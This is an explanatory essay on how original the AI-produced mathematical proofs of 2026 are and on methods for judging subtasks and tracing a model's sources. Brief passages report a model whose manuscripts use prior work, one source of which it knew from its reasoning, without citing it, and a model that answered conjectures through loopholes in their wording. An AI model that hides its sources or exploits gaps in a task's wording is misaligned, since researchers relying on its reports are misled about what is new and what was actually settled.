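The October and November results are even harder to fit into the old pattern. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can give even slightly better approximations than the standard ones unless P = NP. This is a mixed case. Such proofs work by constructing a translation from one problem to another, but Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the construction is completely new.

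In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). This means that no calculation with polynomially many additions and multiplications can produce the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant. Another OpenAI proof from that month shows that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Both results apply to every possible method of calculation. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in the same month, is also a general statement. AI also kept producing famous counterexamples, but its results on general theorems are no longer clearly behind.

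These results do not settle whether models have learned to sense which approaches are promising, because a finished proof doesn't reveal how many paths the system tried. Brown acknowledged that OpenAI had failed on other major problems before its August announcement, but the company did not disclose how many, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* points out. The Erdős attempts are the nearest thing to a controlled test, but their results are ambiguous. Six successes in six attempts, one of them for $47, are hard to attribute to luck, but one success in three attempts, at $617, is about what Gowers's account would predict.

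Gowers says he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, a question about how large a set of points can be without containing three in a line. He also suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that developers have partly shielded from the mathematical literature, and looking for a pattern in what they solve. With the strongest models, nobody can be sure whether a deep idea came from the search or from a paper in the training data.

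## Did the AI proofs of 2026 need new ideas?

Most of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 combined known methods in ways that nobody had tried. A smaller part contains constructions for which specialists know no precedent, and several theorems already rely on one set of ideas from November. These judgements depend on comparison with earlier work, which specialists have done carefully for some famous results but nobody has done for others.

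### Solutions that were already in print

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions across more than a thousand papers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website in 2023. "Open" on the site means that Bloom and his readers know of no solution, and at first the label was a poor guide to whether anyone had solved the problem.

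On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He and Liam Price had got the proof from GPT-5.2 and believed this was the first open Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 Erdős conjectures marked open. The team solved four problems and found forgotten solutions to nine more, so about two-thirds of its successes were already in print.

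New solutions came soon afterwards. On January 4, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and nobody could find an earlier proof. GPT-5.2 had made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been due more to prompts that made the problems seem hard than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

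By May, Gowers thought that a model had a good chance of finding any easy argument that people had overlooked (*A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, 2026). He added that models' clever-looking arguments often turned out to have precedents. He did not think this put the models far below people, since much of human mathematics also consists of combining known techniques.

The solution to Problem 1196 impressed mathematicians more. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}, in which no number divides another. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reports that mathematicians saw "glimpses of original 'thought'" in such solutions because the models made surprising connections between subfields. A surprising connection is still a new combination, and finding one can be the hardest part of a proof.

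### One idea and the expert closest to it

After Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a question in the spring of 2026, the person who knew the nearest earlier work described exactly what the model had added, which is rare.

Adding h members of a set of k whole numbers, with repeats allowed, gives a number of different sums that depends on the set. Mel Nathanson had asked how large the members must be for such sets to achieve every possible number of sums. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had built suitable sets partly from geometric series such as 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, in which very few sums coincide. For sums of four members, the only coincidences come from equations like 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0. But the numbers grow exponentially, and in a set of 20 members the largest is already about 69 billion.

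The model found a way to keep this kind of coincidence without the series. It started from a set of numbers u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ that has no coincidences between short sums, then added 4u₁, 4u₂, …, 4uᵣ. The only short coincidences in the new set are those built from u + u + u + u = 4u. Mathematicians have known since 1938 how to make such starting sets from fairly small numbers, so the bound on the size of the new sets' members fell from exponential in k to a fixed power of k, about k^(10h³).

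Rajagopal wrote that he would have been very proud to find this idea after a week or two, and that as far as he could tell it was completely original. The model found and proved it in less than an hour. He said the rest of the proof was very similar to his own. The starting sets were already known, and the new idea was to use them inside his proof. Gowers put the result at the level of a reasonable chapter in a doctoral thesis in combinatorics.

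Whether this counts as a new idea depends on how closely one looks. A specialist in sums of sets sees an original device, while a historian of the field would probably see a known kind of set used in a new place. Most disagreements about the larger results below arise for the same reason.

### Erdős's grid and the unit distance problem

In May, AI disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points can be one unit apart. This was the first AI result that many mathematicians called historic. A square grid of n points with spacing 1 has about 2n pairs one unit apart, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

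In 1946 Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If the spacing is 1/√65, two points are one unit apart when they differ by a steps in one direction and b in the other, with a² + b² = 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 such moves from any point, which gives about 8n pairs. With 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 in place of 65, there are 32 moves and about 16n pairs.

The extra moves come from factoring in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of each prime gives different numbers at the same distance from zero:

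(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Each additional prime that splits in this way doubles the number of moves. But the primes get larger, and the grid has to be wide enough to fit the moves, so the number of moves grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could do essentially better.

OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called algebraic number fields. Each has a degree, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. In a field of high degree, a single prime can split into many factors, so a few small primes can supply more choices as the degree rises, and larger primes aren't needed. The number of moves then grows exponentially with the degree. The number of points also grows exponentially, as long as the whole numbers of these fields don't become too sparse. To avoid this problem, the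 model used infinite class field towers, which are sequences of ever larger fields. It used the theory of Golod and Shafarevich to show that such towers exist.

If the construction at degree d has n = A^d points and B^d moves from each point, then each point has n^δ moves, where δ = log B / log A. Since δ does not depend on d, the number of pairs is about n^(1+δ) as d grows, which contradicts the conjecture. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that 0.014 works. The gain would be too small to notice in any set of points one could draw, because n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n is about 10⁷¹.

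Number theorists already knew the towers and the theory behind them, and the link between Gaussian integers and unit distances was eighty years old. The new step, which the model found and carried out, was to use the towers in place of part of the argument based on Gaussian integers. Noga Alon of Princeton called the use of these tools elegant and clever. The number theorist Arul Shankar went further and said that the proof showed models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Gowers would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

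OpenAI chose the remarks in its announcement, so they probably lean favourable. Even there, Bloom gave only "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. He thought they had learned that number theory has much more to offer such questions than they had suspected.

Other people's use of the idea is better evidence. Bloom and three colleagues soon used related techniques to show that a long-standing conjecture about sums and products, which Erdős helped pose, fails for real numbers. A footnote in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists this paper and four others that followed the May result, two of them about how hard computing tasks are. The combination was therefore useful well beyond the problem it solved.

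### The ten results of August

The same announcement, from early August, describes ten results by an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. They range from sphere packing to quantum games, and OpenAI said the tokens used to find them cost roughly $2,000. The company did not say which parts of the arguments were new, so specialists had to assess that.

Gowers gives some detail on two of them. One gave the first example of a group that is not *sofic*, meaning that its multiplication cannot be approximated arbitrarily closely by rearrangements of finite sets. The literature already contained several proposals for building such a group, and he doubted that many experts had firmly believed none existed.

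He had once worked on the second problem himself. The problem is to find the fewest triangle-free graphs (sets of lines in which no three lines form a triangle) that together cover every line among n points. If you keep dividing the points into halves and take the lines between the halves, you need log₂ n graphs. A better method divides them into five parts each time. The ten lines among five points form two loops of five lines each, neither of which contains a triangle, so each round needs two graphs. The total is 2 log₅ n, about 14% fewer.

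Gowers had then tried to improve on this by using sparser graphs that need an unbounded number of colours, which turned out to be the right direction. The AI proof shows that the number of graphs needed, divided by log n, tends to zero. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime. For both problems, people had already suggested the right direction, and the model found the proof.

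A third result is that if two players who share quantum states play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen found that the paper's technically interesting parts were buried in its fourth section and introduced as if they were the obvious thing to do. He was in awe of the result, but the accompanying Lean proof gave him no understanding of it, and he expected that understanding to take time. Until readers understand what the new step is, they can hardly tell whether it has a precedent.

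### Thirty-eight problems from the October release

On October 6, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts, which made this difficulty much worse. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow mentions complaints that they were badly written, but points out that early versions of human proofs are often no clearer.

*What the Machine Invented*, by Ying Xie of Kennesaw State University, is the broadest attempt to sort the new from the old. It divides the release into 372 families of closely related papers and examines 38 of them. For each, an AI system read the papers, picked out up to about three techniques that seemed central to the proof, and searched the literature for the closest matches. Xie then gave each family one or more of four grades: the "new" and "new combination" described earlier, "incremental" for a variation on an established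 technique, and "unclear" where the evidence did not settle the question.

Xie's grade for the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is simply "new". To prove that a puzzle is hard, complexity theorists translate a known hard problem into it using a *gadget*, a set of constraints that is easy to satisfy given a true solution. The AI proof's gadget adds a large hidden alphabet and a deliberately nonlinear rule for turning hidden symbols into visible ones. Random noise in the hidden symbols rarely changes the output of the honest rule, but it disturbs every sufficiently rich family of linear rules. An existing theorem then applies unchanged. Xie's grade agrees with the view of Dana Moshkovitz, quoted earlier from Scott Aaronson's October post, that the construction is completely new. She is a specialist in this problem, so her judgment is much stronger evidence than an automated search.

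The proof about Thompson's group F got the grade "new use; leaning new". A group is *amenable* if it has finite subsets that barely change when you multiply all their members by any one of the group's generators, and mathematicians had long disagreed about whether F is amenable. The proof assumes that it is and gives each member of such a subset a point in an infinite-dimensional ball. Each point is f(the average of certain other points), where f is a function from a 1983 paper by Benyamini and Sternfeld that moves every point of the ball by at least some fixed distance. If the subset barely changed, the averages would have to agree, and f would leave some point almost where it was. That is impossible, so F is not amenable. The function was more than forty years old, but Xie's search found nobody who had used it for a question about groups.

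The proof that all free group factors are the same is an example of a plain "combination". These factors are algebras of operators, one for the free group on two generators, one for three, and so on. The proof combines known facts about random operators with known calculations with words in a group. Xie also noticed that the proof would refute a conjecture of Connes and Shlyakhtenko, which the manuscript does not discuss.

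The one "incremental" family is a claim that a moving fluid under an outside force can carry out any computation. Because the force isn't fixed in advance, you can first choose a flow that behaves like a computer, then define the force as whatever the equations need to produce it. The flow comes from older designs for reversible computing, and the remaining work is to show that the force is smooth and dies away as required.

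| Grade in Xie's tables | Families | Example |
|---|---|---|
| some form of "new" | 16 | Unique Games Conjecture |
| mixed, or leaning towards "new" | 12 | Thompson's group F |
| combination | 9 | free group factors |
| incremental | 1 | computation in forced fluid flows |
| unclear | 0 | none |

Xie gives no totals because so many grades are mixed. The counts above come from sorting the labels in the tables, and another reader could move several families between the first two rows.

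Some of the proofs also use earlier work without citing it. The manuscript on fast-moving charged particles uses an idea close to one by Cheverry and Ibrahim. The model knew their paper, which appears six times in the published summary of its reasoning, but the manuscript never mentions it. A reader who trusted the manuscript's reference list would have overestimated how much of it was new. The proof that two large n × n matrices can be multiplied in about n^2.25 operations follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, also without citing it.

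Xie found no new foundational theory comparable to motives or perfectoid spaces. Mathematicians developed these bodies of definitions over years, and they reorganised large parts of algebraic geometry and number theory. The devices in the October proofs are much smaller, but at least one has already been useful elsewhere. Xie used a lemma from a proof about circuits of depth three (three layers of logical operations) to obtain a bound for circuits of every fixed depth.

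The study has serious limits. No specialist has checked the grades, and for some families the AI system relied partly on its training instead of a fresh search. The families Xie graded make up about a tenth of the release, and Xie chose them because their problems were prominent. Famous problems have resisted the standard methods for a long time, so their solutions may well contain more new devices than the solutions in the other 334 families.

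A rough calculation shows how much missed precedents could matter. Suppose 30% of the devices have a precedent and the search finds 60% of those precedents. Then 12% of all devices would be old but labelled "new", along with the 70% that are new. About one in seven of the devices labelled "new" would therefore be old, which is two or three of the 16 families. The 30% and 60% are guesses, but the search would have to be very poor to change the general picture.

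### How the proof of VP ≠ VNP works

The November proofs that the permanent needs more than polynomially many operations are easier to judge, because several specialists explained them within a week. In *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, Lowengrub (2026) reduces the argument to a single inequality about graphs.

Each graph (a set of points joined by lines) and number q of colours defines a polynomial. For each colouring of the lines, every point gets a variable that depends on the colours of the lines meeting there, and these variables are multiplied together. The polynomial is the sum of these products over all colourings. If the graph is a triangle, the polynomial is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a product of three q-by-q matrices, so matrix multiplication is one of the simplest cases.

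Now let β be the smallest number of lines you have to cut in order to split the points into two parts, each with at least a third of them. The inequality says that computing the polynomial takes at least

K × q^(√β/2)

operations, where K is a positive number that depends on the graph but not on q. For a square grid with m points on each side, β is m. If VP and VNP were equal, some fixed power of q, say the tenth, would be enough for every such grid, apart from a factor that depends only on the grid. But a grid with 500 points on each side needs at least a constant times q^11, so for large q the tenth power is too small. A larger grid rules out any other fixed power in the same way.

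That last step is short. The hard part is proving the inequality, which according to Lowengrub takes relatively advanced new techniques that connect the rank of tensors (tables of numbers with three or more dimensions) to Euclidean geometry. A companion paper uses the same framework to show that the exponent 2.25 for matrix multiplication cannot be improved and to prove several other lower bounds.

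Other specialists emphasise the older parts. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), describes Anthropic's proof as a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, a tool for comparing tensors. It splits the problem into two cases, one handled by a rank argument and the other by diagonalisation, the method behind the earlier example of a string of 0s and 1s that is missing from a list. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalisation "the oldest trick in the book" and finds the techniques in the two companies' proofs similar, though he says he understands little of them so far.

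These descriptions are compatible, because the outer structure of the proof is old and the new part is a geometric way of measuring tensors that makes the structure work. Specialists had been preparing a different approach. For about 25 years, a programme that Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry. Fortnow says the new proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry.

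The two companies' proofs may be similar because both companies' models started from OpenAI's October proof about matrix multiplication, which also worked with Strassen's spectrum and had been public for more than six weeks. If so, the idea developed through a series of AI results, with each one becoming part of the literature for the next.

### A proof without a readable idea

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the opposite case. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked on it with Claude, released it on November 20. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

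The theorem is settled, but nobody can compare its method with earlier work until someone extracts an argument from the November proof's code. The October release contained a step towards the theorem, a proof that the zeros in question never have a real part above 7/8 (the hypothesis puts them all at 1/2). Xie graded that proof as a combination leaning towards new. Nobody can say yet whether the November proof develops the same ideas.

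A reader can check every step of a proof without grasping its idea. Fortnow recalls that as a graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours verifying a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his adviser asked for the intuition instead of the details, and he had none. All mathematicians are in the same position with the Riemann proof, which is many thousands of times longer.

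### Has any proof met Gowers's standard?

Gowers made the 2016 cap-set proof his standard in August because it completely eclipsed the earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying, and led to a burst of activity as people worked out what else the method could do. A cap set is a set with no three points in a line. Before 2016, the best upper bound on the size of a cap set in n dimensions was 3ⁿ divided by slightly more than n. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt lowered it to about 2.756ⁿ, using a short argument with polynomials that Croot, Lev and Pach had just invented for a related problem.

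He set this standard after the unit distance proof and the ten August results, so he evidently did not think any of them met it. The two best candidates since then are the Unique Games gadget and the geometric framework behind VP ≠ VNP.

The framework does well on the first and third features. In August, OpenAI's best bound for the permanent was that any arithmetic formula for it needs on the order of n⁴/log n operations. A formula can't reuse its intermediate results, so bounds for formulas are easier to prove than bounds for general circuits. Less than four months later, the bound for general circuits grew faster than any power of n. The framework has also settled matrix multiplication, and outsiders were writing explanations within days. The specialists' accounts are mixed on the second feature, because the specialists praise the geometry but find much of the rest familiar.

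The testimony that it is unlike earlier work is clearest for the gadget, but so far there is less evidence that it has other uses. Gowers's standard depends on his own surprise, so other people can only guess how he would apply it. Both candidates seem to come much closer to meeting it than anything he was considering in August, but neither appears to have shown yet, as the cap-set method did, that a very short argument had been within everyone's reach.

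### Answers and concepts

Some mathematicians think the number of solved problems is the wrong thing to count. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, begins with a remark by the geometer William Thurston that mathematics produces clarity and understanding rather than theorems by themselves. Bessis gives one of his own best theorems as an example. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminary definitions are right, and the preliminaries are easier still. The achievement was finding the right definitions, which a list of solved problems would not record.

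On this view, the Riemann proof adds very little for now, and the October release would matter mainly for its gadgets and lemmas. The objection is that concepts often come out of attempts to prove theorems. The tensor geometry, for example, arose from answering questions posed decades earlier.

Nearly every result of 2026 answers an existing question, which limits what we can learn from them. Gowers pointed out in May that people in combinatorics usually start from a problem and reason backwards, whereas people in other fields often start from a circle of ideas and see where it leads. To do that well, they have to tell interesting observations from uninteresting ones, and he did not know how good models would be at it. The famous proofs give no evidence either way, because people had already decided that the questions were interesting.

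Terence Tao has a different worry, about how mathematicians work and share ideas, and it applies whether or not the AI proofs are original. In a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced in September, he compared good open problems to a non-renewable resource that people are mining. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. If concepts grow out of long work on a problem, a quick solution may prevent a new one from appearing.

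### Why originality is hard to prove

A literature search can show that an idea is old by finding one earlier paper, but it can't completely show that an idea is new. The proof of Problem 333 looked new to everyone involved until someone remembered a 1977 paper that answered the exact question on the website. A technique used within a proof is much harder to trace, since an earlier version may use different notation, belong to another field or take up half a page of an unrelated paper. Training data also include lecture notes, forum posts and unpublished drafts that a literature search would miss.

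Even finding a precedent would not show how the model came to use the idea. The model might have recalled the earlier argument or worked it out again, as Boden's schoolgirl did with Euclid's theorem. The published summaries of a model's reasoning help a little. If a source appears in the summary, as with Cheverry and Ibrahim, the model knew it, but the model may also have absorbed an idea in training and used it without citing a source.

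Gowers's proposed test avoids this problem by using weaker models partly shielded from the mathematical literature. If such a model produced an argument that looked like the result of deep thought, the argument would be much less likely to have come from the literature. Gowers thought this would be easier than testing the strongest models, but still not easy.

No one appears to have published such a test. First Proof has the same aim, but it withholds only the answers, so the models still have access to the rest of the literature. That is how Schwartz's own published proof helped three of the four systems. The experiment by Zeng and colleagues on the number zero is closer in design because it removed a subject from the training text, but its models were tiny and the subject was single-digit arithmetic.

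A cheaper way to shield a model from a known idea is to train it only on text that predates the idea. For example, a developer could use only text written before May 2016 and ask the model for a better bound on cap sets. Success would show that a model can find an idea of that quality without having read it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on so much less text, and without the synthetic problems that today's systems learn from, might be too weak. The developer would also have to keep out all later text, since one lecture note with the polynomial argument would invalidate the result.

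## How can a researcher judge a subtask before giving it to a model?

Without running the model, a researcher can estimate how close a subtask is to things the model has probably learned, though nobody can prove that an idea has no precedent. She writes the subtask down exactly, splits it until every piece is either clearly standard or clearly not, looks for the nearest known result and notes what is still new. The little evidence that exists suggests that such estimates rank subtasks sensibly but are unreliable as probabilities.

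### Writing down what would count as success

A model answers the question as written. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. The model answered 11 of the 92 conjectures that were still open when the test began, but two of those answers relied on gaps in the wording. One statement allowed a constant to be zero, which made an equation trivial. The other omitted a technical condition from the original problem. Both answers were correct, but neither settled what the researchers who posed the conjectures wanted to know. Three more items on the list did not state a clear true-or-false question.

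In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) recommends avoiding the loose notation mathematicians use with each other, and writing "prove or disprove" whenever the statement may be false. A researcher often has to turn an open-ended question into several statements. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom put three conjectures into their benchmark, one for each number.

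The wording of a subtask also limits what the model returns. Liu and Ronnie Cheng asked Rethlas whether certain polynomials attached to matroids (an abstract version of sets of vectors) have only negative real zeros. Rethlas, a program in which one copy of a model writes proofs and a fresh copy checks them, found a counterexample in just under five hours. Liu and Cheng then turned its construction into a general method, which also refuted a second published conjecture about the same polynomials. The model had done what the prompt asked but had not identified the second conjecture. A researcher who wants the method as well as the answer should ask for the method in a separate subtask.

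If the researcher plans to check the result in Lean, the formal statement needs the same care. Jiang and colleagues point out that a Lean translation can compile, and even be provable, without meaning the same thing as the original statement.

### Splitting until the standard parts come loose

*Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of its search engine who wanted a reference for a fact about smooth varieties, which are shapes without corners defined by polynomial equations. The fact is that, over a certain kind of number system, such a shape always contains a point whose coordinates belong to that system. The user saw that this would follow from a standard theorem on the local structure of smooth shapes if points with coordinates in the system were also dense in ordinary n-dimensional space. The user searched for this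 density lemma instead of the original fact, and the first result was a more general version of the lemma.

Splitting a problem helps a researcher judge its parts. A part is small enough when she can either name the method she expects to see in the proof or say why none of the methods she knows would work.

The right size for a subtask also depends on the model. Liu helped build Danus, a system for models of the GPT-5.5 generation, in which workers spent about ten minutes on each small step. Its successor for GPT-6 Astra, Pharos, assigns harder subtasks that take one to two hours, because Danus had been limiting the stronger models. Subtasks that were a sensible size in the spring of 2026 may already be too small.

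Often the researcher can't be sure that she has listed the right lemmas. In one run, Danus proved 3,157 facts, and the final theorem needed 499 of them. When Pharos found a new proof of a result in algebraic geometry, it proved 273 facts and used four. If the researcher doubts her lemmas, finding the right ones is a separate subtask.

### Searching by word and by meaning

A subtask may already be a known theorem. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 preprints withdrawn by their authors, 2.5% of them because the results were already in the literature. The researchers who withdrew papers for this reason had presumably searched for earlier results, but a keyword search finds a result only if whoever proved it used the same words.

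The engine that Alexander and colleagues released in March 2026 searches by meaning. It covers 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries, nearly all from research preprints. A language model first described each one briefly in plain English, without symbols. An embedding model then turned each description into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The engine does the same to a user's query and returns the theorems whose lists are closest to the query's list. With a small embedding model, the right theorem appeared among the first 20 results for 25% of queries when the model used the plain descriptions, compared with 9% when it used the raw formulas.

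To test the engine, three research mathematicians wrote 111 queries from memory, each describing a theorem they knew. With its best embedding model, the engine placed the right theorem in the first 20 results for 45% of the queries. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search found the right theorem for 20% and Gemini 3 Pro for 27%. Google returns only papers, not theorems, and it found the right paper for 38% of the queries, compared with 57% for the engine. Most of the queries concerned algebraic geometry and analysis, and newer chatbots are probably better at this, so the exact figures matter less than the engine's failure to find more than half of the theorems, all of which were in its collection.

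A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a result is new. Suppose a researcher thinks her lemma is equally likely to be in print or not, and her search would miss it 55% of the time if it were. After she finds nothing, the chance that it is in print is still 0.275/0.775, or about 35%. A second failed search, independent of the first and with the same miss rate, would lower this to about 23%.

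It helps to run the second search in a different collection. Liu recommends Matlas, which covers 8.51 million statements from published papers and more than 1,900 textbooks. It also helps to describe the object instead of naming it. In *Large Language Models in Math* (2025), Aaron Pixton recalls suspecting that every connected graph should have a natural vector space whose dimension is the number of its spanning trees (the ways of joining all its points without making a loop). That is hard to express in keywords, but a chatbot suggested a few papers that included exactly what he wanted. He warns against trusting a chatbot's account of what such papers contain.

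After finding the nearest result, the researcher has to read its hypotheses. One of Rethlas's proofs relied on a theorem from a copyrighted book. Rethlas's rules required it to quote every external result in full, so it cited a survey article instead, but the survey's version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed. The researcher should also check a model's claim that a problem is open. When GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra drew up the list of 100 conjectures, it described five as open that others had already settled in published work.

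### Looking in the training data

A literature search shows what people have published, but the model may have learned from a different collection of texts. For a few models, researchers can search the training data directly.

One tool for this, infini-gram, looks for exact sequences of tokens, or n-grams. It lists every position in the training text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all repeats of a phrase next to each other, such as the two occurrences of "the rank" in "the rank of the sum is the rank". To look up a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry alphabetically, then repeats this with the remaining half of the list. For a text of four trillion tokens, this takes about 42 steps.

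*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that applies this lookup to whatever a model writes. For each word of an answer, the system finds the longest passage that starts there and also occurs word for word in the training data. It discards passages that lie inside longer ones and shows the user the documents that contain the rest. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the system finds pieces such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began" in an answer about the singer Celine Dion. The system also merges overlapping passages, so a highlighted stretch may not occur as a whole anywhere in the training data, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026).

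The program can do this because the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, publishes their complete training data. Nobody outside the companies that develop GPT-6 Astra and Claude can build such an index for those models.

A membership test estimates whether a text was in a model's training data from the probabilities the model assigns to it, so the researcher doesn't need a copy of the data. Training raises the probability of the texts it includes, so an unusually probable text may have been among them. Suppose a model gives the words of a lemma a typical probability of 0.6 each, but only 0.2 for a rewording that means the same. The gap suggests that the original wording was in the training data. Fixed phrases such as "let G be a finite group" are probable anyway, so a fair test compares the text with rewordings, or with the probabilities from another model. Even then, a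 passage that occurred once among trillions of tokens may have too small an effect to detect. Companies also generally don't reveal the probabilities that their strongest models give to a text the user supplies. For those models, an outsider can run the truncation test described earlier, which needs only the model's answers.

### Why finding no match proves little

All these techniques match wording, but a mathematician wants to know about mathematical methods. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 paper, measures the effect of changed wording in program code by testing OLMoTrace on snippets with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets, because few of them contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a method that compares overlapping fingerprints of the code. The score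 measures how near the top of the results the true source appears. Each new name breaks the matching text into shorter pieces, which also appear in many unrelated documents.

Mathematicians often state the same thing in different notation and words. "Let G be a finite group acting on a set X" and "let Γ be a finite group that permutes the points of Ω" are the same assumption but share only a few words in a row, so a text search for one can miss the other. A method can also be used in a different field on different objects, which makes it even harder to find by searching, and the studies of pretraining data described earlier suggest that procedures matter most for a model's mathematics. An exact match can mislead too, because it is evidence about the statement but gives almost no evidence about whether the method is familiar.

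### A lemma about sums, in five pieces

The first of Erdős's problems is to find how small N can be when a set of n different whole numbers between 1 and N has no two subsets with the same sum. For n = 4, the smallest possible N is 7, as in the set {3, 5, 6, 7}.

Suppose a mathematician needs a looser version, in which up to r subsets may share a sum. For r = 2, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} works because its 16 subsets have sums from 0 to 10, and no sum occurs more than twice. She wants to know how small N can be when r is fixed and n is large, and she splits the question into five subtasks.

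She starts with a lower bound, which she hopes is N ≥ 2ⁿ/(4r√n). The nearest known result is a bound of this form for r = 1, due to Erdős and Leo Moser. Pick a subset at random by tossing a coin for each number. The variance of its sum is a quarter of the sum of the squares, so at most nN²/4, and the standard deviation is at most N√n/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, at least three quarters of the 2ⁿ subsets have sums within N√n of the average. That range contains at most 3N√n whole numbers, each of which is the sum of at most r subsets, so

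(3/4) × 2ⁿ ≤ 3rN√n,

and the bound follows. Allowing repeats only adds the factor r, so the piece is new in its statement and nothing else. By this point she has proved it herself, which is a common result of looking for the nearest theorem.

Next she wants a set that comes close to the bound. The powers of two have distinct subset sums because binary representations are unique. Adding one more number at most doubles the number of subsets with a given sum, since a subset either contains the extra number or doesn't. With j extra numbers, r can be 2ʲ, and N is 2ⁿ/(2r). As in the previous subtask, the statement is new but the methods are familiar.

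She would also like a table of the smallest possible N for r = 2 and small n. The method is plain computer search, but the size of the search is new. There is a set of seven numbers up to 44 with distinct subset sums, so N = 44 is large enough for eight numbers when r = 2, and a program has to try at most 177 million sets. For ten numbers, the same reasoning gives a limit of 161 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ sets, so the program needs a cleverer way to rule sets out.

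The fourth piece is to prove or disprove that N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ/r. For r = 1 this is Erdős's conjecture from 1931. Before September 2026, she would have learned from a careful search that the piece contained a famous open problem, and she would probably have asked a model to prove it. Adamczewski and Bloom have since published GPT-6 Astra's disproof, which shows that for any ε > 0 there are sets with distinct subset sums and N at most ε × 2ⁿ. She can now settle the piece in two lines by combining this theorem with a simple trick. If she starts from such a set instead of the powers of two and adds j extra numbers, she gets N at most ε × 2ⁿ/r.

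The remaining subtask is to find the true growth rate, which is somewhere between 2ⁿ/√n and 2ⁿ. When Adamczewski and Bloom wrote, nobody knew it even for r = 1, so this subtask is at least as hard as an open problem. It may need ideas that no paper on subset sums mentions. GPT-6 Astra's construction used matrices whose determinants tend to zero, and Bloom found the construction more natural to think of in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Adamczewski and Bloom's summary includes an easier subtask, which is to find how large n must be for a given ε. The proof doesn't give this, but they think a little more work would probably supply it.

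A reasonable set of estimates for the strongest models of late 2026 might look like this.

| Piece | Nearest known result | New in its | Chance that a model gets it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| lower bound | Erdős–Moser bound for r = 1 | statement | over 95% |
| simple construction | uniqueness of binary notation | statement | over 95% |
| table of small cases | known values for r = 1 | size | over 95% for eight numbers, perhaps 50% for ten |
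| disproof of a fixed fraction | GPT-6 Astra's disproof for r = 1 | combination of methods | over 90% with that theorem in the prompt, perhaps 50% without it |
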